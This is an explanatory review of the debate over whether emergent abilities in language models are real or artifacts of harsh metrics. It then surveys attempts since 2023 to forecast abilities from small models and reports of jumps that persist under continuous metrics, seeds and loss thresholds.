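They began with small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. The average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks got larger. The researchers then invented a metric, the share of test images with an error below a fixed cut-off, and for certain cut-offs this share stayed near zero before rising sharply. In a second experiment, transformers learned to classify handwritten characters, and their accuracy on single characters rose steadily with size. When the models got credit only for classifying several characters in a row correctly, their performance seemed to jump. A third experiment, with handwritten digits and an older type of network,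 gave the same result for sets of up to ten digits.

These experiments show that a harsh metric alone can produce a chart like those in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. The original jumps may still have had a different cause, because a network that really did change abruptly could produce a similar chart.

### What the paper claims and what it does not

The wording became more cautious between versions. The April 2023 preprint called the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities", while the conference version called it "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities". Both versions say that large language models may still have emergent abilities and that the criticism applies to previously reported ones. The conference version adds that a metric may explain some jumps while real breaks in a power law explain others. It also calls the quantization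 model, in which networks learn separate units of knowledge, an interesting hypothesis that deserves more study.

Schaeffer made stronger claims in publicity than in the paper. In *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, he attributed the mirage entirely to the choice of metric and said of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming." The arithmetic tests and image experiments cover only a few narrow tasks, so they don't support so broad a forecast. By September 2024 he was more tentative, saying in Imbue's podcast interview *Rylan Schaeffer, Stanford* (2024) that "the jury is definitely still out" on whether the abrupt changes come from the models or from their evaluation.

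### When errors are not independent

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that token errors are not really independent, but for a single question, the link between loss and exact match does not require independence. A language model writes one token at a time, so its chance of producing the whole answer is the chance of the first token, times the chance of the second given a correct first, and so on. The loss measures these probabilities. If the model picks each token at random according to its own probabilities, the chance of an exact match is the exponential of minus the total loss.

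The difficulty comes from averaging over questions. Suppose a model gets 90% of tokens right on ten-token answers. If its mistakes are scattered at random, it gets 35% of the answers fully right. If it instead answers nine questions perfectly and gets every token of the tenth wrong, its token accuracy and exact-match score are both 90%. Exact match exaggerates a gradual improvement less when the errors cluster in a few hard questions, so the first table shows an extreme case.

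Accuracy can also change during a long task. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect at the first step, yet the best, with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have stayed above 50% for 68 turns. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into earlier turns, the models made more mistakes later. Larger models were no less prone to this, but reasoning models largely avoided it.

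One mistake can therefore lead to several others, so even a partial-credit score is harsher than it seems. Sinha and colleagues still find the simple formula useful as a rough guide. If each step succeeds with probability p, a model can complete about ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps half the time, which is 7 steps at 90% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9%, a gain of less than one percentage point, can make tasks ten times as long feasible.

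Son, Ko and Choi (2025), in *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage*, found a similar pattern in newer models. Their questions combine Korean customs with arithmetic, such as working out someone's zodiac sign from clues about age and forms of address. Models trained with less than 2 × 10^25 FLOP scored almost zero, and scores rose sharply above that threshold. The researchers used the weaker models to fit a straight line for each step of the solution. These lines predicted the five best models' performance well on every step except the last, which in the zodiac questions is a simple division. Son and colleagues conclude that small errors probably accumulated across the steps.

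Their evidence only partly fits that explanation. Accumulating errors should bend the curve a little more at each step, so a failure confined to the last step is somewhat surprising. The researchers expected that dividing the tasks into smaller steps would make the trends linear, but they did not test this. Each type of question had only 50 examples, so the lowest possible score above zero was 2%.

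### Whether partial credit is the right measure

Jason Wei replied to the critics in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He accepts that some jumps become smooth under another metric but denies that this makes them unimportant. For example, someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. Wei thinks giving 37 partial credit because it is closer than −2.591 would be arbitrary and would help little in testing whether a model can add.

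Sanmi Koyejo, the Stanford paper's senior author, defended partial credit in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*. In the article's example, 100 + 278, an answer of 376 seems much more accurate than −9.34. But edit distance does not measure how close an answer is to the correct number. Berti and colleagues point out that a model answering 2724 for 4237 + 5487, which is 9724, could be wrong by a single token yet off by 7,000. An answer of 9723, off by only 1, would get the same score. Edit distance may still detect that a model is learning something about the digits, but it is a poor measure of how useful the answers are.

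Miranda compared partial credit with school exams, in which a pupil who forgets to carry a one still gets some marks. The comparison works better for tests that examine a model's working than for those that compare the digits of its final answer. The usefulness of partial success also depends on the task. A translation with one wrong word is often usable, but a wrong digit can make a bank transfer fail. The paper acknowledges in its limitations that the best metric depends on what people want.

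Windows on Theory concludes that not all emergent abilities are a mirage, because many real tasks consist of several steps that must all succeed. A user would then see a sudden gain even if models improved gradually at every step. The earlier example of a job that needs ten abilities has the same structure, except that each ability there was either present or absent. Gradual improvement at each step makes some warning possible, if researchers can identify the steps before any model completes the whole task.

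Wei also argued that some jumps remain when the metric changes. On three writing tasks, Wei and colleagues had used partial-credit scores including BLEU and ROUGE, which give credit for words that a model's text shares with reference answers. Schaeffer and colleagues respond that these two metrics are themselves sharp. In their simulations, both scores drop steeply when the token error rate rises slightly, for example from 5% to 10%. Standard BLEU checks for matching sequences of up to four words and multiplies the results, so a perfect three-word answer can score zero.

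That response does not cover all of Wei's evidence, because the loss curve bends too, most clearly when models convert phonetic symbols to ordinary spelling. Wei also mentions tasks where performance worsens over several model sizes and then improves sharply. Exact match rises whenever token accuracy rises, so it cannot turn steady improvement into a decline. Later experiments found other sharp changes under continuous metrics. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, concludes that the metric explains some but not all reported cases.

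### Smooth in hindsight

Finding a smooth curve after the large models exist is much easier than using one to predict their performance beforehand. Wei wrote that he had seen no substantial evidence that a smooth substitute metric could forecast exact-match or multiple-choice scores. He noted that developers could predict GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models with less than a thousandth of the compute, but that other abilities remained unpredictable even from a model with half the compute.

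The computer scientist Tianshi Li made a related objection in Quanta Magazine. The Stanford paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will improve abruptly, or when, so in her view the abilities are still unpredictable. Alex Tamkin of Anthropic praised the paper for separating the parts of multi-step tasks but said that jumps also occur in single-step predictions and under continuous metrics. Xia Hu of Rice University expected that better measurement would not explain away emergence in larger future models.

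The formula suggests a way to forecast. A developer could measure the loss on correct answers in several small models, extend the trend to a larger one and convert the result into an exact-match score. This conversion magnifies any error in the prediction. If the developer predicts a token accuracy of 95% and the true figure is between 92% and 98%, exact match on ten tokens could be anywhere from 43% to 82%. That range would still be far more informative than the small models' exact-match scores, which would all be zero.

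A forecast of this kind would fail if the loss bent sharply beyond the largest model tested. Caballero and colleagues had met the same problem with four-digit addition when they increased training data instead of model size. For multiple-choice tests, the forecaster also has to predict how the model spreads probability over the wrong options. In a 2024 follow-up, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues identify this as a major reason such scores are hard to predict. They report that switching to the Brier score does not solve the problem.

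## 2023 to 2026: forecasting when an ability will appear

If a model's chance of success improves smoothly even when its score jumps suddenly, researchers should be able to measure that improvement in small models and extrapolate it to larger ones. Several groups have tried this since 2023. Their shortest forecasts were for models with two to four times the compute of those they measured. The longest were for models with at least a thousand times the compute, and concerned tasks that existing models could already do some of the time.

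### GPT-4's programming score

OpenAI made the best-known forecasts while training GPT-4. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company fitted a power law plus a constant to the losses of smaller models, each trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The curve predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code with high accuracy.

The second forecast concerned an ability. HumanEval is a set of programming problems in Python, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI found that smaller models approximately followed

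−(mean of log pass rate) = α·C^(−k)

where C is training compute, α and k are positive constants, and the mean is over problems. Suppose the left-hand side is 4, which means a typical pass rate of about 2%, and k is 0.25. A thousand times more compute divides the 4 by 5.6, and the typical pass rate rises to 49%. A steady trend in this quantity can therefore look like a jump in the ordinary score.

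OpenAI fitted the formula to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and registered its predictions before training ended. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as good for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. OpenAI published a chart for only one group and gave no figures for how far off its predictions were. It also withheld the details of its models, so nobody else could repeat the exercise.

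Pass rates near zero are hard to measure, so OpenAI used only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once in a large number of attempts. The forecast's success shows that a weak ability can grow predictably over a thousandfold increase in compute, but it isn't evidence about abilities that the smaller models lacked altogether.

The same report includes a task on which the smaller models' results were misleading. "Hindsight neglect" tests whether a model can judge if someone was right to take a bet, in cases where a good bet lost or a bad one won. It came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Among earlier models, accuracy fell as size increased, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

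### Counting very rare successes

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to measure abilities that an ordinary test would score as zero. The method, PassUntil, has the model answer the same question repeatedly until it has succeeded r times, where r is usually 1 or 2. If that takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. The researchers stopped after about 100,000 attempts, so they could detect success rates as low as about one in 100,000.

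The estimate is rough for any single question. If a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts on average and r is 1, the average of 1/K is about nine times the true rate, because a few lucky early successes pull it up. Hu and colleagues measured the larger model the same way as the smaller ones, so the comparison between forecast and result is still reasonable.

To make a forecast, they assumed that the success rate P depends on the number of parameters N as

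P(N) = exp(−c·N^(−α))

which makes log(−log P) a straight line when plotted against log N. They trained two series of models on different data, fitted the line to models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and predicted the results of a model with 2.4 billion. In one version they fitted a single line to the average success rate. In the other they fitted each question separately, because easy questions approach 100% while hard ones are still near zero. For the hardest questions they also used the loss on the correct answer.

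| Task | Actual success rate | Error, one line for all questions | Error, one line per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.99% | +9% | −0.05% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.28% | +21% | +3% |
| Working out dates | 0.35% | +9% | +2% |
| Naming a film from emojis | 0.26% | −9% | +19% |

The errors are relative to the actual rate. The paper's abstract gives only the 0.05% error, which is the smallest of the four and probably partly due to luck. The forecasts also covered only about a 2.6-fold increase in compute, because the models grew from 1.5 to 2.4 billion parameters and each trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The larger model still failed at least 94% of the time on every task, so the experiment did not test whether the formula holds through the steep part of the curve.

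Hu and colleagues tried eight BIG-bench tasks in which a model has to pick up an unusual pattern from examples. On five of them, success improved faster at larger sizes than the formula's straight line predicts, which they called "accelerated emergence". The other three had too few usable measurements because the smallest models never succeeded.

They proved that requiring several steps cannot produce this acceleration if each step follows the formula. The easy steps drive the early progress, and the hardest step later holds it back, so the curve bends the other way. They suggest instead that a network contains several mechanisms for the same task, and that one which is useless in small models improves faster with size and eventually takes over. A formula with two mechanisms fitted the data well, but they did not look for the mechanisms inside the models or forecast any of these tasks. If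 they are right, even very precise measurements of small models could miss the mechanism that matters later.

PassUntil also requires that guessing almost never succeeds. On a question with four options, random guessing is right a quarter of the time, which hides small improvements.

### From compute to loss to accuracy

When Meta planned its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, it used a different method to predict the model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the researchers first trained small models with between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP and fitted a straight line relating the logarithm of compute to the loss on the correct answers. They then fitted an S-curve relating that loss to accuracy. For the large model, they estimated the loss from the line and converted it to accuracy with the S-curve.

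Meta tested this forecasting method on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. The large model was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, 3,800 times as much as the largest of the small models, and the forecast only slightly underestimated its score. Meta shows the gap in a chart but doesn't state its size.

The second step extrapolated much less far than the first because Meta also fitted the S-curve to its older Llama 2 models. The largest of these had used about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, and the new model used only about 45 times as much compute. Without these older models, Meta would have had to guess much of the S-curve from models that did poorly on the test.

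In their 2024 study of multiple-choice tests, Schaeffer and colleagues found that most of the predictability is lost in the conversion to accuracy. They tested five families of models on twelve benchmarks and calculated how closely the models' results on each question tracked training compute. When the result was the log probability of the right answer, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of ARC Challenge questions. That share fell to 40% when they divided the probability of the right answer by the total for all the options, a step needed to compare the options. For accuracy, the share was lower still.

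Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.4. If it splits the remaining 0.6 evenly among three wrong options, each gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it puts the whole 0.6 on one wrong option, it answers incorrectly. Even an exact forecast of the right option's probability therefore isn't enough to predict whether the model will answer correctly.

Larger models usually give more probability to the wrong options as well as the right one, but at a given probability for the right option, the probability of the wrong ones can differ by several orders of magnitude. Averaging over many questions does not remove the effect of this variation, because moving probability from one wrong option to another matters only when one of them rivals the right answer. Schaeffer and colleagues propose fitting a separate trend to every wrong option of every question, though they had not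 shown that such trends would hold in larger models.

Meta's S-curve assumes that, for a given loss on the right answer, the wrong options attract about as much probability in the new model as they did in the old ones. This was evidently accurate enough to predict the average score on ARC Challenge, but one test and one model are not much to generalize from.

### Predicting one ability from others

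Most researchers cannot afford to train a family of models just to make a forecast. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used models that others had already published. Training compute is a poor way to compare models from different developers, since some get much more out of it than others, so they replaced it with a measure of general capability:

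1. They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight standard tests, including MMLU, HumanEval and ARC Challenge.
2. They reduced the eight scores to three weighted combinations, which together accounted for about 97% of the variation between models. The first was close to an overall average and accounted for nearly 80% by itself. The other two mainly reflected mathematics and programming.
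3. They fitted an S-curve between a weighted sum of the three combinations and accuracy on the task they wanted to predict.

Their tests included four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. For the last two, the researchers fitted the curve to 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model (8.4 × 10^22 FLOP), and tested it on 30 others trained with up to 75 times as much. They lowered the compute limit to a quarter of that for the two arithmetic tasks, because many of the 47 models were already nearly perfect at them.

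With so many models on one chart, the apparent jumps became steep but smooth S-curves. Ruan and colleagues could often use models that did only slightly better than chance to predict where the curve would rise, with much smaller errors than forecasts based on compute. They published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them four months later against 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama. The predictions for the emergent tasks held up well. The same method used weaker models to predict GPT-4's scores on two tests of multi-step tasks, such as using software tools.

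This is good evidence that abilities rise together, but the method cannot predict what a planned model will be able to do, because it requires the model's scores on the standard tests, which exist only after training. A developer could estimate those scores from compute, since within each family the main combination rose in nearly a straight line with the logarithm of compute, but the estimate would add its own error to the forecast. An ability that depends on something the standard tests don't measure could also depart from the curve without warning.

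### Bringing the jump forward

All these methods need some models that already succeed at the task, if only rarely. Snell, Wallace and colleagues tried to forecast without such models in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024). They noticed that finetuning models on examples of a task makes the jump appear in weaker models, and that using more examples makes it appear in even weaker ones.

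They described a model's score on a task by its pretraining loss L:

score = A·max(E − L, 0) + B

The score stays at the floor B until the loss falls below E, and then rises in a straight line with slope A. E is thus a loss threshold of the kind that Du and colleagues had reported earlier in 2024. With D examples for finetuning, the threshold was approximately

E(D) = k·(log D)^α + C

where k, α and C are constants to be fitted. Snell and colleagues finetuned weak models on different amounts of data, down to a few hundred examples, and located the threshold for each amount. They then extended the curve to the handful of examples in a few-shot prompt, which gives the threshold for a model with no finetuning at all.

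For the test, Snell and colleagues used copies of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model, saved at different points in its training, to predict when the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions would start to succeed. The predicted loss threshold was within 0.1 of the true one on all four benchmarks. They also left out the stronger copies to measure how early they could have made an acceptable prediction. The first model to succeed on MMLU had used 4.3 times as much compute as the strongest copy in the forecast. The ratio was 3.9 for the word problems in GSM8K, 2.3 for judging whether sentences are grammatical, and 1.9 for common-sense questions. On GSM8K, one prediction between two good ones failed, probably because of noise.

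An error of 0.1 in the loss corresponds to a large difference in model size. In a second experiment, Snell and colleagues finetuned the three Llama 2 models on APPS, a set of hard programming problems. Without finetuning, even the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of them. The researchers predicted that the jump would come when the loss was about 0.15 lower. By their own conversion, this would take a model of about 325 billion parameters, more than four times the size of the largest Llama 2 model, with a likely range from 250 to 500 billion. Nobody could check this forecast, because it applies to a larger model trained on the same data as Llama 2.

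Snell and colleagues acknowledge that a fourfold lead is far short of the thousandfold lead that OpenAI reported. The two are hard to compare, since OpenAI extended a curve that had already begun to rise. Snell and colleagues don't know why finetuning moves the threshold. It may reveal an ability that the weak model already has, or speed up a change that further pretraining would have produced. The method also requires training examples. These are easy to find for school mathematics, but they may not help much with tasks that combine many skills.

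### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

An average score can stay flat while performance on easy and hard questions moves in opposite directions. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models on six multiple-choice tasks that had shown jumps in performance, and sorted the questions by how well the weaker models did on them. Performance on the hardest questions first got worse with scale and then improved, while performance on the easiest rose, fell and then rose steadily. The two patterns roughly cancelled each other out until performance on the easy questions began to rise again, at about the point where the overall score began to rise sharply.

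A question from MMLU suggests how a model can get worse before it gets better. The question is in which direction heat *doesn't* flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. The right answer is "cold to hot without external energy", but the weaker models gave it the lowest probability of the four options. They gave a much higher probability to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right if the question did not contain "doesn't". A model that has learned some physics but doesn't account for the negation does worse than one that guesses, as on the hindsight neglect task.

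Part of the pattern may come from how Wu and Lo sorted the questions. They counted a question as easy if weak models did well on it, but some weak models do well without knowing the answer. One of their easy questions asks what share of Americans supported the Social Security Act in 1935. The options are 90%, 70%, 50% and 30%, and the weaker models gave them average probabilities of 0.44, 0.30, 0.17 and 0.09. A bias toward early options or large numbers would produce the same descending order without any historical knowledge. As models lose such biases, they would do worse on questions where the bias had helped and better on those where it had hurt.

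Wu and Lo used the two patterns to make forecasts. Using only models below the threshold, they fitted one curve to the easiest third of the questions and another to the hardest third, then extended both curves and averaged them. On MMLU the average predicted the coming rise, while an S-curve fitted to overall accuracy did not. On arithmetic the S-curve also did fairly well, but it missed the acceleration.

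The test was easier than a real forecast, because Wu and Lo identified the threshold by eye from the full set of results and then used every model below it. A forecaster in the middle of the plateau would not know how close the threshold was. Wu and Lo also chose a degree-five polynomial for the easy questions and a degree-two polynomial for the hard ones after seeing the patterns they wanted to fit. Degree-five polynomials can swing wildly outside the range of the data. Splitting a benchmark by difficulty is still a simple check, and it can reveal changes in performance when the overall score is flat.

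### How often the trend is regular

Researchers who report a successful forecast have usually chosen a task on which forecasting works. Lourie and colleagues used a less selective sample, the 46 tasks of an earlier study of scaling, and found that scores closely fit a regular trend on only 18 (39%). On the other 28, scores fell with scale, changed direction, were noisy, showed no trend or jumped.

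The results also depended on the text used to measure loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, RedPajama looked better when they measured loss on C4, but C4 looked better when they measured it on computer code. A forecaster who relies on loss therefore has to choose which text to measure it on, and there is no general rule for making that choice.

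Some of the irregularity comes from the experiments. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in two separate projects. Performance on CommonsenseQA changed direction in one project and followed a clean trend in the other, which used a different number of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in one project only because that project's models were too similar in loss. A trend was visible in the other project, whose models covered a wider range of losses. The 39% figure therefore reflects common practice in 2024 and 2025, and better experiments might raise it. Lourie and colleagues make the same point, and compare the situation to the early days of neural networks, which were hard to train until people learned how.

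The study that supplied the 46 tasks partly answers the criticism. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, it found that averages over dozens of benchmarks follow clearer trends than individual tasks. Such averages are useful to a developer choosing between training methods, but much less useful for predicting whether the next model will have a particular ability, which is the question emergent abilities raise.

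In 2026, some researchers looked for better measures than the ordinary loss. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes one such method, rBridge, which weights a small model's loss by a leading model's written reasoning so that the loss matches the task more closely. rBridge needs a stronger model that can already reason about the task, so it would suit a developer testing small models better than a forecaster interested in an ability that no model has yet.

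*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) still describes task performance as scaling much less smoothly and reliably than loss. One reason is that further training after pretraining can change a model's scores substantially without changing its pretraining compute. The paper therefore estimates the score that the best models reach with a given amount of pretraining compute, and checks whether this upper boundary is stable over time. The boundary may be the more useful number for anyone preparing for a new ability, because it estimates the best that a developer could get out of a model, but a better training method can move it too.

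## 2024 to 2026: sudden gains that remain under continuous metrics

Schaeffer and colleagues had proposed that a real sudden gain should appear under every reasonable metric, including those that change gradually with a model's probabilities. From 2024, several groups reported gains that stayed sharp under continuous metrics. One group traced the gains to a threshold in the loss. Others found that the gains depend heavily on the random seed and on when a model learns which earlier tokens to attend to.

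### A threshold in the loss

Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by their loss instead of their size, since a small model trained on a lot of text can beat a larger one trained on less. Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model, for example, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU and used less compute. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, they trained 31 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They trained three of these, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, and tested copies saved about every 43 billion tokens. The other 28 had between 300 million and 6 billion parameters and were trained on at most 500 billion tokens.

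Du and colleagues tested models on six English and six Chinese datasets. When they plotted scores against loss, models of all sizes fell on the same curve, so a small and a large model with equal loss did about equally well. When they plotted scores against compute, models of different sizes fell on separate curves for most tasks.

On eight datasets, including trivia and reading comprehension, scores improved from the beginning of training. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the GSM8K word problems in English and Chinese. Scores on these stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, which means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 11%. They then climbed gradually, so only the start of the rise was sudden.

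None of the 28 smaller models scored clearly above chance on these four datasets, so the threshold of 2.2 comes from the three long runs. Du and colleagues confirmed the general link between loss and scores in LLaMA and Pythia, but could not look for the threshold in either. The largest Pythia model never beat chance on MMLU or GSM8K, and Meta had not released intermediate checkpoints of LLaMA.

"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" (2024) repeated the comparison for MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The probability of the right option stayed flat until the loss fell to the threshold, then rose. The Brier score, for which lower is better, started to improve earlier, but it fell below 0.75, the score for giving all four options equal probability, only after the models passed the threshold. The earlier improvement may therefore only reflect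 the models becoming less overconfident.

Du and colleagues applied the same check to the four BIG-bench tasks on which Schaeffer and colleagues had made LaMDA's jumps disappear. If Schaeffer's team divided the Brier score by the number of options, as Du and colleagues suspect, assigning equal probability to every option would score 0.25 on the two tasks with two options, 0.1875 on the task with four and 0.16 on the task with five. Only the largest LaMDA model did better. On this reading, the smooth curves mostly show small models approaching equal probabilities.

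Du and colleagues propose a new definition: an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. If L is the loss, η the threshold and 0 the score for guessing, then

score = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where f rises as L falls. For a fixed amount of training data, the loss depends on the number of parameters N as L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, so a model passes the threshold when

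N > N₀·(η − L∞)^(−1/α)

Here L∞ is the loss that an extremely large model would reach with that much data, and more data lowers it. Suppose α is 1/3, η is 2.2, and extra data lowers L∞ from 1.9 to 1.8 without changing anything else. The gap η − L∞ grows from 0.3 to 0.4, and the required model size shrinks by a factor of (4/3)³, or about 2.4. This helps explain why Wei and colleagues found the same ability at different sizes in different model families.

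The definition has two weaknesses. It does not require a sudden gain, because f can rise at any speed. It also relies on loss, which depends on the training text and how the developer tokenizes it, so other developers cannot apply the 2.2 figure to their own models. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* cites a study that avoided the tokenization problem by measuring loss per character. Across 31 models and 12 benchmarks, the correlation between this loss and scores was about −0.95. That supports the link between loss and ability, but a linear correlation cannot show whether there is a threshold.

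### Knowing the answer and choosing the letter

Part of the jump on MMLU may come from the format of the questions. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, distinguishes two ways to ask a multiple-choice question. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt lists the options and the model must give the right letter. In the cloze format, the tester puts each answer after the question separately and compares the probabilities the model assigns to the text of each answer.

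Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, tested ten 7-billion-parameter models in both formats. The models differed only in their starting weights. After training on 210 billion tokens, they averaged 25.9% on MMLU in the multiple-choice format, barely above guessing. In the cloze format they averaged 37.5% and had improved steadily throughout training.

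The researchers then trained a 13-billion-parameter model for longer. Its multiple-choice score jumped at about 800 billion tokens and overtook its cloze score. The probability of the right answer jumped too, so the metric did not create the effect. The co-authors included Schaeffer and Koyejo, two of the three people who wrote the "mirage" paper.

The smaller models evidently had some of the answers already. The larger model's sudden gain was probably in connecting an answer with its letter. This skill is narrower than a jump on a 57-subject exam suggests, but it affects the score. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 gets 78.7% in the multiple-choice format and 60.6% in the cloze format.

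The same explanation could apply to C-Eval, but not to GSM8K, which is not multiple choice. Du and colleagues scored it only by exact match after several steps of reasoning, so the metric may still have produced the flat stretch on GSM8K. They think the four late datasets are simply harder, because scores improved from the start on RACE, a reading test with a format similar to MMLU's. The shared threshold of 2.2 may therefore have more than one cause.

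### Two clusters of outcomes

Most scaling charts show a single training run at each size, so they can't show how much of a jump is due to luck. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, with hints marking the position of each digit, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At each size they trained 200 models that differed only in their random seed. At many sizes the models split into two groups, one that solved most of the 40-digit problems and one that solved very few.

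When scores fall into two clusters, a gradual change can become a jump. Suppose a successful run always scores 95%, a failed run always scores 5%, and larger models succeed more often.

| Model | Chance of success | Mean score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 10% | 14% | 5% |
| Second | 40% | 41% | 5% |
| Third | 60% | 59% | 95% |
| Largest | 90% | 86% | 95% |

The mean score rises fairly steadily, while the most common score jumps from 5% to 95% between the second and third sizes. A researcher who trains one model of each size has a 68% chance of seeing a single clean jump. The jump falls between the second and third sizes in 29% of cases, one step earlier in 19%, and one step later in 19%. In another 28% of cases, the ability appears at one size but is missing at a larger one.

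Zhao and colleagues found that the most common score on addition jumped at a certain network size, while the mean and the share of runs that scored above 20% rose more gradually. On a second task, counting, some seeds produced a nearly straight scaling chart and others a sharp jump. The same seed gives unrelated starting weights in networks of different sizes, so each chart is in effect a series of independent draws.

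To check whether exact match had created the clusters, they scored each answer by the largest loss on any of its tokens. The clusters remained under this measure, which is continuous but, like exact match, penalizes an answer for a single bad token.

### Minimum capacity and the visible jump

Highly successful runs on the addition task first appeared with three layers, or two attention heads per layer, which Zhao and colleagues call the minimum capacity for the task. At that point, scores split abruptly into a high and a low cluster without first rising gradually as a group. Most runs at the minimum capacity still failed, and success became the most common outcome only in larger models. On the counting task, single-layer models counted almost perfectly at the lengths used in training but never managed longer sequences, however wide the models were.

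A chart with one run per size is therefore likely to put the threshold too high. If one run in ten succeeds at the smallest capable size, a researcher who trains one model at that size has a 90% chance of wrongly concluding that it is too small. The researcher would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

Chance can also produce U-shaped scaling. As Zhao and colleagues made the counting models wider, mean accuracy first fell and then recovered. The successful runs kept improving, and only the probability of success dipped.

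### Relearning MMLU

Hundreds of full training runs of a large language model would be too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues started from existing Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones, then trained the whole model further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times with different random weights.

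When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most runs of the smaller model scored close to zero because they did not reply with a valid option. At 10%, one cluster of runs stayed near zero and another scored 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored around or above 25%, which the larger model already did consistently at 10%. The loss on the MMLU answers also formed clusters, and a statistical test found that the smaller model's results at 10% were very unlikely to come from a distribution with a single peak (p < 0.001). The loss on the training text had only one peak, so the clusters did not reflect some runs going badly in general.

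This evidence is weaker than it may seem. Guessing on MMLU gives 25%, so a model can reach the "successful" cluster just by learning to answer in the right format. Reinitializing part of a trained model is also quite different from training a new one, because all 80 runs shared the layers below the replaced ones, which already held most of what Qwen had learned. The researchers also chose the mixture to make two demands compete. The experiment shows that whether a model relearns a format can depend on luck, but it doesn't establish that this is true of what a model learns in the first place.

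Zhao and colleagues trained models from scratch on a grammar task, again with 80 seeds for each set-up. The models had to turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while a simpler rule moves the first auxiliary verb and gives an ungrammatical question. The training examples fitted both rules. The scores of three-layer models formed a single cluster around 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100% on sentences where the two rules give different questions, but some scored 0% because they had learned the simpler rule. When the researchers instead varied the kinds of sentences in the training data, even the mean score across seeds jumped from near zero to 80%, so averaging over seeds does not always smooth out a jump.

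Luck seems to matter much less on ordinary benchmarks. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine extra versions of each Pythia model from 14 to 410 million parameters, varying both the starting weights and the arrangement of the data. Average accuracy was similar across seeds, except in two runs whose loss had also spiked during training. Madaan and colleagues' ten models typically differed by only about 0.2 points on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, and 1.1 points on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Yet van der Wal and colleagues found only moderate agreement between seeds on individual questions, about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models with the same average can answer different questions correctly, so a stable benchmark score does not rule out luck in narrower abilities.

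### Copying attention patterns into an earlier model

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used these Pythia models, with ten seeds at each size, to examine what changes inside a model when an ability appears. For each ability, they gave the models a single prompt and looked for the first saved copy of each model that ranked the right next token highest. One prompt repeated a string of tokens but omitted the last one the second time. Others tested whether the model could continue a numbered list or work out which of two people in a sentence was the recipient.

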